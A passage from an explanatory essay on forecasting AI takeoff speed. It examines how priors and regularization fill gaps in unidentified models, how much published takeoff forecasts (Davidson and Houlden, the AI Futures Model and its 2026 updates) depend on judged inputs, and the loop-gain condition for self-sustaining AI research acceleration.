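Software progress may also depend on compute in a way that σ does not capture. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training models of different designs and sizes. Their 2025 estimates of efficiency growth were lower for small models than for large ones. Epoch AI reports that they compared a modern Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an LSTM, the older design it replaced. In training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match the Transformer. At 3 × 10^16 operations, it needed 26 times as much.

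A company that adopted the Transformer once and then scaled up its training thirtyfold would therefore have recorded a further fourfold gain in efficiency without discovering anything new (own calculation). Extrapolated to 10^23 operations, the total gain since the LSTM exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of this gain comes from the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The other innovations that Gundlach and colleagues examined contributed little, and their benefits did not grow with scale.

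If this is right, the usual estimates of r count gains from buying more chips as gains from research. Raising σ would not fix that, because the limit comes from training compute, not from a shortage of experiments. The error could be large, since on a logarithmic scale Gundlach and colleagues' growth rate for small models is only 44% of their rate for frontier models (own calculation). But 44% is not a good estimate of how much progress would continue on fixed hardware, because compute would be fixed at today's very large scale. A new algorithm that works best in large training runs would still deliver its full benefit at once, and only the additional gains from further scaling would disappear.

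None of the experiments used more than 10^18 operations, so the figure for 10^23 extrapolates the trend by five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also did not study improvements after the main training stage, and they relied on other work to estimate the contribution of better data. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's account, thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, partly because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Gains from data may depend less on scale, although nobody has measured this well.

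Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would also look for different algorithms. While compute was growing several-fold a year, companies had good reason to favour methods that improve with scale. Without that growth, they could look for methods that save compute at the current scale, or combine many small improvements that add up regardless of scale. Ho suspects that such algorithms are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found more of them already. But the small number found so far is weaker evidence about what millions of AI researchers would find, especially if few people have been looking.

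Readers of *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, an online discussion of the study, drew different conclusions from the study's result. One thought it made a software-only explosion unlikely, or at least slow. Another replied that if two changes produced 91% of the progress, nobody can know what a third would do.

Forecasters share this uncertainty. Ho expects strong compute bottlenecks but gives roughly a 15% chance that software could improve 100,000-fold within a year. Davidson, who expects weaker bottlenecks, gives a 10% to 40% chance of a gain that large with no new hardware.

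## What do priors and regularization add where the data are silent?

When the data allow many takeoff speeds, forecasters who want a single estimate usually either add a penalty to the estimation problem (regularization) or start from a prior. The most common penalty is equivalent to a prior. Along a flat direction, where the parameters can change without affecting the fit to the data, the estimate comes entirely from the penalty or the prior.

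### Ridge regularization

If a record of balanced growth gives an r of 1.39, every pair on the line λ = 1.39β matches the record equally well, so an ordinary fit has no single best answer. Ridge regularization (or Tikhonov regularization, after the mathematician Andrey Tikhonov) adds a penalty for distance from a target (λ₀, β₀) that the analyst chooses. The analyst then minimises:

(λ − 1.39β)² + μ·[(λ − λ₀)² + (β − β₀)²]

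The first term measures the misfit and is zero everywhere on the line. The weight μ (mu) sets how much the penalty counts. If μ is very small, the solution is the point on the line closest to the target. Suppose the target is λ₀ = β₀ = 1. Substituting 1.39β for λ in the penalty and setting its derivative to zero gives:

1.39·(1.39β − 1) + (β − 1) = 0, and therefore β ≈ 0.82 and λ ≈ 1.13

With these values, the formula used earlier puts a tenfold speed-up about 20 months away. If the target is 0.5 for both parameters, the solution halves to β ≈ 0.41 and λ ≈ 0.57, and the speed-up then takes about 39 months (own calculation). Both solutions fit the record perfectly, so the 19-month difference comes from the choice of target.

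Making the penalty weaker does not help, because for any μ above zero the target alone determines how far along the line the solution lies. A larger μ also pulls the solution off the line, which changes r. With a target of 1 and μ = 1, r falls from 1.39 to about 1.27 (own calculation).

Statistical software usually sets the target at zero. Here that would give λ = β = 0, meaning research effort has no effect and the speed-up never happens. Ridge regularization is still useful for many forecasts because they barely depend on the flat direction. If research effort keeps growing at its old rate, every pair on the line predicts the same future progress. In a takeoff, effort no longer grows at that rate, so the takeoff's speed depends on which pair on the line is correct, and the data can't determine that.

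### The penalty as a prior

In Bayesian statistics, an analyst multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are for each parameter value. The result, after rescaling, is the posterior, the probability distribution that takes the data into account. Suppose the measured misfit has normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, and the prior for each parameter is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the target with standard deviation τ (tau). Taking logarithms and reversing the sign gives:

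−log(posterior) = (λ − 1.39β)²/2s² + [(λ − λ₀)² + (β − β₀)²]/2τ² + constant

Multiplying by 2s² turns this into the ridge formula with μ = s²/τ². The ridge solution is therefore the most probable pair of values given the data and a Gaussian prior, and choosing a target means choosing where to centre that prior.

A full Bayesian analysis also gives a spread. If τ is 0.25 and the data fix r almost exactly, a prior centred on 1 gives a 90% probability that the tenfold speed-up is 16 to 28 months away. With a prior centred on 0.5, the 90% range is 25 to 92 months. The probability that it comes within two years is 82% with the first prior and 3% with the second (own calculation).

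More years of balanced growth would not bring the two forecasts together. In *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, Poirier (1998) showed that a Bayesian can always analyse an unidentified model by putting a proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to 1) on all its parameters, but that the data will leave the distributions of some quantities unchanged. If an analyst tries to avoid taking a position by spreading probability evenly over all positive values of β, the prior is not proper, because its total is infinite. The posterior's total may then be infinite too, in which case it gives no probability of a speed-up within two years.

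*Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models* (Giacomini and Kitagawa, 2020) divides any prior for such a model into two parts. The revisable part covers what the data determine, here r. The unrevisable part distributes probability among the pairs (λ, β) that share the same r. An analyst's overall beliefs about β can still change when the data narrow r, because the prior connects the two. But once r is known, the analyst's beliefs about β are those the prior already assigned for that value of r.

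Enough data will overwhelm any reasonable prior only if the data cover periods that differ from one another. Erdil and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for scarce data and note that the results approach ordinary maximum-likelihood estimates as data accumulate. They also calculate that the law of motion, with its three unknown constants, needs growth rates for at least three periods, and more if the data are noisy. Periods of balanced growth are too alike to pin down all three constants, however many are added.

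### Credible intervals and confidence intervals

A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of samples, whatever that value is. The two intervals are usually almost the same when the parameter is point-identified and there is plenty of data. Under partial identification, they can continue to differ no matter how much data is collected.

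If the survey of AI researchers had an enormous sample, the data would fix the bounds at 45% and 85%, and where the true value lies between them would depend on u, the share of silent researchers who would have said yes. A Bayesian who treats all values of u as equally likely gets a 95% credible interval of 46% to 84%. One who thinks the silent researchers probably resemble the others and gives u a bell curve centred on 75% with a standard deviation of 10 points gets about 67% to 83% (own calculation). The confidence region calculated earlier for 10,000 researchers was wider, at 44% to 86%.

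Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, found that this happens generally. In large samples, the usual Bayesian sets leave out parts of the estimated identified set, while confidence sets extend beyond its edges. If the true share in the survey were 85%, both credible intervals would miss it in nearly every large sample. A Bayesian can correctly reply that a share at the very edge was improbable under the prior, and that the intervals are right 95% of the time on average over that prior, but the survey data can't be used to test the prior.

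The interval of 16 to 28 months above is of this kind. With r fixed at 1.39 and no limit on λ or β, any time longer than about four months fits the data (own calculation). A reader who sees only the interval could easily mistake it for a measurement with a modest error.

### Why a uniform prior is not neutral

Giving every value the same probability still adds an assumption, because a prior that is uniform in one quantity is usually not uniform in another. Suppose r is 1.39 and β lies between 0.2 and 2, so that a tenfold speed-up takes between 10 and 77 months. The table shows three ways to spread probability evenly over these same possibilities (own calculation).

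| Probability spread evenly over | Median time to a tenfold speed-up | Probability that it comes within two years |
|---|---|---|
| β | 16 months | 73% |
| The logarithm of β | 26 months | 47% |
| The time itself | 43 months | 21% |

The differences arise because takeoff time is more sensitive to β when β is small. All times above 43 months come from values of β between 0.2 and 0.36, only 9% of its range. A uniform prior on β therefore strongly favors a fast takeoff, even if the analyst never thought about takeoff times. The endpoints also matter, since increasing the upper one from 2 to 4 raises the first probability from 73% to 87% (own calculation).

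Economists long argued about the same problem in structural vector autoregressions, which model how a shock, such as a rise in interest rates, spreads through an economy. The data determine how the variables move together, but researchers need a rotation matrix to translate those movements into separate shocks, and many rotations fit the data equally well. Researchers commonly put a supposedly uninformative prior on the rotation. According to Giacomini and Kitagawa, Christiane Baumeister and James Hamilton strongly warned against this in 2015 because it can make the results look much more informative than they are.

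In a model with two variables, the rotation is a single angle, and the immediate effect of a shock on the first variable is proportional to the cosine of that angle. If all angles are equally likely, the effect is more than 90% of its largest possible size 29% of the time, compared with 10% under a uniform prior on the effect itself (own calculation). A uniform prior on the angle therefore favours large effects, even if someone chose it to avoid favouring any result.

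### Using every prior that fits

Giacomini and Kitagawa's remedy is to keep a single prior for what the data can revise and to allow every possible prior for the rest. The analyst then reports the lowest and highest posterior probability of a claim across all those priors. Nobody has to list the priors, since Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that two simple rules give the answer:

- The lowest probability is the posterior probability that the whole identified set satisfies the claim.
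- The highest probability is the posterior probability that at least one value in the identified set satisfies it.

For takeoff, the analyst draws many values of r from its posterior and, for each, calculates the fastest and slowest speed-up that any allowed pair (λ, β) can produce. The probability of a speed-up within two years is at least the share of draws in which the slowest comes within that time, and at most the share in which the fastest does.

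For example, Erdil and colleagues' 90% interval for r in computer vision runs from 0.82 to 2.42. If the logarithm of r is normally distributed with that 90% interval, the probability that r is above 1 is about 85%. The lowest and highest probabilities are the same, because every prior in the class must give r the same distribution. The result is very different for a claim about timing. The table shows the probability of a tenfold speed-up within two years of full automation, starting from today's speed and ignoring shortages of compute (own calculation).

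| Assumption about λ | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any positive value | 0% | 85% |
| At most 1 | 0% | 54% |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | 10% | 54% |
| Exactly 0.75 | 38% | 38% |

With no restriction on λ, the evidence on r only rules out a probability of fast takeoff above 85%. Each assumption narrows the range, as in the survey with missing answers, though here it is a range of probabilities. The data support the 38% in the last row no better than they support 10% or 54%, even though it looks like the most useful figure.

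The agreement about r does not extend to whether progress would accelerate, because that also depends on compute. If a prior can put all its weight on σ below 1 and on experiments needing as much compute as before, the lowest probability of sustained acceleration falls to zero, while the highest remains 85% (own calculation).

Giacomini and Kitagawa take as given the part of the prior that data can revise, since its influence disappears as data accumulate. But the computer vision data contain only one growth rate, so Erdil and colleagues' prior for r probably still has some influence on the 85%.

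The method can also reveal assumptions that fit the data badly. An analyst might believe that λ is at most 1 and β is at least 1. Together these beliefs imply that r is at most 1, which has a posterior probability of only 15% (own calculation). Reporting this figure separately keeps doubts about the assumptions apart from the conclusions drawn from them.

Giacomini and Kitagawa suggest measuring how much of an interval's precision comes from the unrevisable prior. Their measure is 1 minus the ratio of the ordinary credible interval's width to the robust interval's width. The robust interval must hold the required probability under every prior in the class. In the enormous survey, it spans the full 40 points from 45% to 85%. By this measure, the uniform prior on u accounts for 5% of the precision, and the bell curve for about 61% (own calculation).

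In their application to monetary policy, every reported robust 90% interval included zero, so they could not rule out that an interest-rate shock had no effect. When they assumed only the signs of certain effects, the standard Bayesian results depended largely on the prior. Stronger economic assumptions narrowed the range and made the choice of prior matter less. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) compares the standard and robust methods for shocks to the oil market. It also notes that, in several earlier applications, robust checks showed that much of the apparent information came from the part of the prior that data cannot revise.

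Allowing every prior can also be too cautious. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, argue that neither a single prior nor complete ambiguity usually describes a researcher's beliefs well. They propose starting from one prior and admitting others close to it. For example, the prior that spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of β gave a 47% chance of a tenfold speed-up within two years. Admitting every prior within a distance of 0.1, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, widens this to 25–69% (own calculation). The analyst still has to choose the distance, which the data cannot determine either.

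### The case for informative priors

The first row of the table above allows priors that nobody holds. One of them puts all its probability on λ = 100, which would mean that 1% more researchers nearly triples the rate of discovery. Some familiarity with research is enough to rule this out, without any data on AI companies, and ignoring that knowledge makes the range wider than anyone's real uncertainty. Capping λ at 1 is a stronger assumption and lowers the top of the range from 85% to 54%.

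Evidence from other industries can narrow the range further. Economy-wide estimates of β (3.1 from Bloom and colleagues, 2.4 from later work) support a positive β. But each estimate depends on an assumed λ, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes as hard to separate from β, so the evidence from outside AI also has a flat direction in λ and β.

Borrowing β without the λ that accompanies it can give absurd results. If β is 2.4 and r for AI is 1.39, λ has to be 3.3, which means doubling the number of researchers would speed up discovery tenfold. The tenfold speed-up would take between eight and nine months with this λ, compared with about 30 months with the λ of ¾ that accompanies the same β (own calculation).

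Computer chess is a better source because its uneven history let Erdil and colleagues estimate λ and β separately, but an analyst must still choose which parameter to transfer. With r at 1.39, using the chess value for λ (0.39) gives 55 months, and using the one for β (0.48) gives 33 (own calculation). Transferring λ seems more reasonable, because it describes how well people can work in parallel, which may be similar across software projects. β depends more on how many good ideas are left in a particular field.

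Other research also points to a λ below 1. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs. With r at 1.39, a tenfold speed-up within two years requires a λ of at least 0.95, so this evidence makes such a fast takeoff less likely but does not rule it out. If r is 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, a λ of 0.56 is enough (own calculation).

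A prior counts as evidence to the extent that different observations would have changed it. A prior for λ based on computer chess passes this test, because a different record of testing and progress would have produced a different estimate. It may still be a poor guide to AI research, but people can argue about that by comparing the two fields. A ridge target of 1 fails the test if the analyst chose it only because 1 is a round number. A uniform prior on β also fails if the analyst chose it only because the equation was written in terms of β.

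Many working assumptions lie between these cases. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, sets λ for software at 0.4 and takes r to be about 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues' estimates. Dividing λ by r gives a β of 0.32. Software data support the value of r, but the sizes of λ and β depend on the choice of 0.4. With these values, the simple formula used here, which leaves out the rest of the model, puts a tenfold speed-up about six years away. *GATE* allows for uncertainty in β of roughly a factor of ten. If that range is centred on 0.32 and r stays at 1.25, the estimate ranges from about two years to 19 (own calculation).

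The strongest practical argument for a prior is that decisions need probabilities, or a substitute for them. A government considering an expensive precaution against a fast takeoff has to weigh its cost against the chance of needing it, and a range from zero to 85% is little help. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) describes two options for a policymaker when the data leave a range: choose a single prior and minimise the expected loss, or consider every prior that fits and guard against the worst expected loss among them. Giacomini and Kitagawa deliberately take no position on which is right.

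Sometimes the choice does not affect the decision. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the probability of a tenfold speed-up within two years is above 5%. Anyone who accepts the illustrative posterior for r and believes λ is between 0.5 and 1 should take it, because the lowest probability in that row of the table is 10%. If the precaution is worth taking only above 30%, the same person cannot decide from the range of 10% to 54%, and has to find better evidence about λ, adopt a prior or use a decision rule that does not need one.

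## How much do published takeoff forecasts owe to their assumptions?

The public usually sees a takeoff forecast as a single date or probability. The forecast depends on both measurements and priors that data have not revised. Two groups of forecasters have published all their inputs, so anyone can change the unmeasured ones and see which conclusions still hold.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

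Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the day a company deploys AI that can do all of its research. By their definition, 30 AI systems then replace each human researcher, each as capable as that person and thinking 30 times as fast. The company's computing power stays fixed from then on, and σ is 1. Three parameters drive the results:

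- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves right after deployment than it did in 2020–2024.
- The returns to research, r, are those for labour alone, because compute is fixed.
- The distance to the limits of software is how much further it can improve, measured in years of progress at recent rates.

A fourth parameter, p, is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when research labour doubles. It sets how quickly progress accelerates or slows, so it gives a position along the flat direction in λ and β. Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. With Davidson and Houlden's median values (p = 0.3, r = 1.2), each doubling at first takes about 3% less time than the one before.

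They count software as doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. They estimate that software has recently doubled every three months by that measure. If deployment speeds up progress eightfold, the first doubling takes 11 days. The program then doubles software repeatedly, adds up the time, and lowers r by a fixed amount at each step so that r reaches zero at the limit. It repeats this for many random draws of the four parameters and records how much progress occurs in the fastest year of each run.

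Half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more compute, on their assumption. Three years of ordinary AI progress therefore equals six years of software progress, or 24 doublings. The simulation gives these probabilities:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the first column to 60% and 20% and warn readers not to trust the exact numbers.

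### Where the inputs come from

Only r starts from a measurement of research inputs and outputs.

| Input | Range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32, median 8 | Researchers' guesses and a simple economic model |
| r for labour alone | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | An estimate for computer vision, adjusted five times |
| Distance to the limits | 6 to 16 years of progress | Comparison with human learning, plus guesses |
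| p | 0.15 to 0.6, median 0.3 | Judgement |

The distribution is uniform for the distance and uniform in the logarithm for the other three.

For the initial speed-up, five AI researchers guessed how many times faster overall progress would be with this much AI labour. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 and averaged 5. Davidson and Houlden converted that average to 10 for software alone. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, the converted figure was 28. Other methods gave 15 and 21, and one gave 5 for a somewhat weaker system. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, below most of these estimates, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

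Davidson and Houlden start their median for r from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, then make much the same adjustments as Forethought did. They double it for new capabilities, raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training, and lower it to 3 and then 1.7 for a fixed stock of chips. Finally, they subtract 0.5 for the easy improvements that will be gone by the time AI does all the research. The step from 3 to 1.7 uses two measured rates of progress in image recognition. The doubling draws on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, which suggested factors of about 1.7 and 2.5. The other steps are mostly judgement.

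The distance to the limits is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 arithmetic operations, against an estimated 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning. That leaves room for roughly a 10,000-fold gain, give or take a factor of 100, before AI learns as efficiently as people do. They also list ways to beat the human brain, such as better data and learning rules that biology cannot use, and guess a factor for each. The guesses multiply to between 10^4 and 10^14. They lowered the upper end to 10^10 because 10^14 seemed extremely high and some gains might overlap. They say they know of no good evidence for p, which reflects how much researchers get in each other's way.

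Davidson and Houlden draw r and p independently, instead of drawing λ and β, because their evidence concerns the ratio. In Giacomini and Kitagawa's terms, r is the revisable part of the prior and p is the unrevisable part.

### Does the 60% survive?

Davidson and Houlden test two changes to the structure of their model. In one, companies have to retrain their systems from scratch, and training runs must get shorter as progress speeds up. This hardly changes the results. The probability of three years' progress in one year is 57% with retraining and 56% without it. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before it takes over the research completely. The probability of three years' progress in one year rises to 59%, but the probability of ten years' progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%, probably because this version also uses a higher r and more distant limits.

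Neither test measures how much the result depends on the ranges for the judged inputs. Except in the last row, the next table uses Davidson and Houlden's distribution for r and changes only the other three inputs. The results are my own calculations from their equations, with p and the distance at their medians unless stated.

| Change to the inputs | Probability of 3 years' progress in one year |
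|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| Initial speed-up fixed at 2 | 40% |
| Initial speed-up fixed at 32 | 74% |
| All three judged inputs at their least favourable values | 15% |
| All three at their most favourable values | 89% |
| Range for r halved, to 0.2–1.8 | 26% |

The first row matches the published simulation, which suggests that the simplified calculation is close enough. Any prior for the initial speed-up that stays between 2 and 32 puts the probability of a threefold acceleration between 40% and 74%. If the priors for all three judged inputs can vary within the published ranges, the probability can be anywhere from 15% to 89%. These ranges therefore do not justify saying that a threefold acceleration will "probably" happen, but they do support the weaker claim that its probability is at least 15%.

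The last row shows that r is also partly assumed. Without the doubling for more capable AI, the other adjustments would give a median of about 0.6. At that value, with the rest of the model unchanged, three years of progress in one year would be unlikely.

The ten-year figure depends mostly on how far software is from its limits. If that distance is less than ten years of progress, the probability is zero by construction. If it is always 16 years, the probability is just under 40% (own calculation). Davidson and Houlden conclude that 30 years of progress in one year won't happen without a major paradigm shift. In their simulation, this follows directly from the 16-year cap on the distance, though they also argue separately that such large efficiency gains are implausible.

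### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers a longer period, from present-day coding assistants to superintelligence. The project had earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The new model divides the path into three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, defined in later updates as AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes all human researchers at the company obsolete. The third ends with superintelligence, AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually every cognitive task is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

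At each moment, the model combines coding labour with compute to calculate the number of experiments a company can run. The median setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.87 (own conversion), so a shortage of compute eventually limits the value of extra coders. The model then multiplies this number by *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, to get research effort. Research effort raises software efficiency through the law of motion used throughout the takeoff literature. Software efficiency times training compute gives *effective compute*, which determines how much of the coding AI can do and how good its taste is.

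Once AI does all the research, improvements in research taste alone can make progress accelerate. For this to happen, taste must improve by more than ideas get harder to find with each doubling of effective compute. This condition held in 38% of the simulations run by Eli Lifland, one of the modellers. In his median case, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last if only taste improved.

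The forecasters estimated how quickly research taste improves by looking at how fast AI had passed through the human range on other measures. Better data on research taste itself could change the 38% a lot. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of the parameters and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". The forecasters also adjust the model's output by hand. Lifland's simulations gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years. He raised this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy.

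### How the Automated Coder's date depends on one parameter

The original version used the trend in *time horizons* to estimate when coding would be automated. An AI's time horizon is how long the software tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reports these figures. The forecasters extended the trend to the time horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need. They also had to decide whether each doubling would take as much progress as the one before, or less.

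METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reports that this one choice could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the modellers, found a smaller but still large effect. When he assumed that doublings get no easier and kept his other inputs, his date moved five years later, to 2034. When he also assumed the faster growth seen since 2024, the date was 2030. The available trend did not settle which assumption was right, so a forecast of around 2029 depended on a judgment about this parameter.

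Kwa built a model with eight parameters instead of 33 to see which results would hold without time horizons. The model assumes that AI approaches full automation of research but never reaches it, and that the tasks left to humans always slow down the rest. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032. In his sensitivity analysis, the date depended most on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much progress it takes to automate more tasks. The date moved past 2036 only when both values were pessimistic.

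The conclusion that most AI research will be automated by the mid-2030s is therefore more robust than a forecast of any particular year, at least while compute keeps growing. But Kwa's ranges are educated guesses too, and he couldn't test the model on earlier years because AI had automated so little research before 2025. His model also does not forecast the takeoff after full automation.

### What changed in 2026

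The forecasters had already shown how much depends on method. In December 2025 they put full automation of coding three to five years later than they had in their April 2025 model. More of this shift came from changes to the model than from new evidence. The changes included counting compute for experiments and allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Part of the shift came from correcting a programming error that had overstated AI's early contribution to research.

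In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts in the opposite direction, toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Much of the change came from data, because METR had revised its measurements and three new models had continued the fast trend. Both forecasters shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo chose 4 months and Lifland chose 4.5.

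Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him, though no measurement required the change. If the time horizon doubles every four months, this change brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the total shift in his median (own calculation).

The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed the method more than the dates. It added two ways to estimate when coding will be automated, one based on revenue and the other on *coding uplift*, or how much faster AI makes software engineers. The two new methods and the existing one gave similar dates. The forecasters then weighted the methods, chose their own inputs and adjusted for what the model leaves out. Their forecasts assume that companies move as fast as technically possible.

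| Forecaster | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three used the same evidence and software. They nearly agreed on how soon the Automated Coder might arrive, but their late-end estimates were 40 years apart.

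A simple version of the uplift method shows why the forecasters prefer it. With Kokotajlo's inputs, AI makes engineers twice as fast today, a gain of 1 over their unaided speed. The gain doubles every five months until it reaches 19, when engineers are 20 times as fast. That takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings, which last about 21 months and give a date of May 2028. The threshold of 20 is a judgement, but raising it to 100 delays the date by only a year (own calculation).

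Present uplift, which researchers can measure, matters about as much. A METR study found that engineers were 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated that they were four times as fast, which may be too high. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, a present speedup of 1.2 gives May 2029 and a speedup of 4 gives September 2027 (own calculation). The new method therefore shifts much of the uncertainty to present uplift, which better studies could settle, but it still assumes that uplift grows exponentially at a steady rate.

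The August version also simulated the training that a company needs before it can use new software improvements, which reduced the chance of a very fast takeoff. No new measurement required this change in method. By contrast, the group updated its comparison of *AI 2027* with events as data came in. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%.

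### The November surprise

In November, METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past prompted a much larger revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI had accelerated progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of such a large acceleration by then below 4%.

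The forecasters kept their distributions for the parameters but discarded every simulated history that did not match the new estimate. In the remaining histories, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the median moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower than in most of those histories. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November, all the forecasters considered it likely to arrive during 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down.

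New evidence clearly forced some revision, but that evidence was an estimate with a wide range. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. The February date also depends on how the forecasters had shaped the tails of their distributions. If fewer than one in 25 simulations match, the whole forecast rests on those few, which include parameter combinations the forecasters had considered unlikely. The mismatch could equally mean that the model's structure was wrong. Lifland and colleagues considered both explanations and reached no firm conclusion.

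In addition to filtering, several simpler extrapolations, using measures such as employees' reports of uplift and the share of tasks automated at Anthropic, put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. These methods make different assumptions, which gives some support to the general conclusion, but they all extend short, recent trends, and several rely on information from the same company.

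### Forecasters looking at the same evidence

People who don't use either model also disagree. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much within some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments or on public forecasting platforms. The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

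These figures are compatible with Davidson and Houlden's 60%, which assumes that AI has already taken over all research. The pilot's participants also had to judge whether that would happen in time, and their question covered growth in compute as well as software.

METR then asked how the answers would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters, so this one piece of evidence would remove most of the gap. The groups also disagreed about four extreme events in society, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year. Experts gave each event a median probability above 18%, while superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close that gap.

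The sample was tiny, some participants seem to have understood the question differently, and individual answers to several questions varied by orders of magnitude. Track records help a little in deciding whom to believe. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it more than experts. That counts somewhat against the 8%, but Todd scored forecasts of AI progress so far, and nobody has yet observed a takeoff. The two groups also do not always differ in the same direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

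### The case for explicit guesses

A simulation may add little when so many of its inputs are guesses, and its precise output may make those guesses look better than they are. The modellers reply that people who forecast without a model make the same guesses without stating them. The AI Futures Project describes a model as a way to weigh many considerations openly. Davidson and Houlden, who call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, have put it online so that critics can enter their own values, as has the AI Futures Project with its own.

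The events of 2026 support this reply. Because Kokotajlo had published a full distribution, readers could see in November that he had assigned a probability below 4% to an acceleration of 1.7. If he had said only that takeoff would be "fairly fast", people might not have noticed a mistake. Explicit inputs also show where people disagree. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland can trace part of the gap between their dates to particular parameters.

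But publishing a guess does not make it better supported, and readers usually see the 60% without the ranges behind it. Modellers could report the central result along with the lowest and highest results across the inputs they set by judgment, which takes little extra work once the simulation exists. This range would still leave out uncertainty about the equations. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about the value of any parameter.

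## Is AI progress already sustaining its own acceleration?

AI progress is self-sustaining if it would keep speeding up with no growth in human staff or computing power. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback loop was still too weak for that, but their conclusion depends on setting r to 1. Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the change to AI. These findings are good evidence that the loop exists, but even a loop too weak to sustain itself could double the pace of progress.

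### The loop-gain condition

Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of these three links to get the loop gain:

loop gain = r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency)

Acceleration is self-sustaining when the loop gain is above 1. This follows from the law of motion. Suppose that each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by m%, where m is the product of the last two responses. If staff and compute stay fixed, R is proportional to A^m, and therefore:

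growth rate of A ∝ A^(λm − β)

The growth rate rises with A if λm > β, or equivalently if r × m > 1. The earlier condition, r > 1, is the special case where research effort rises in proportion to efficiency (m = 1).

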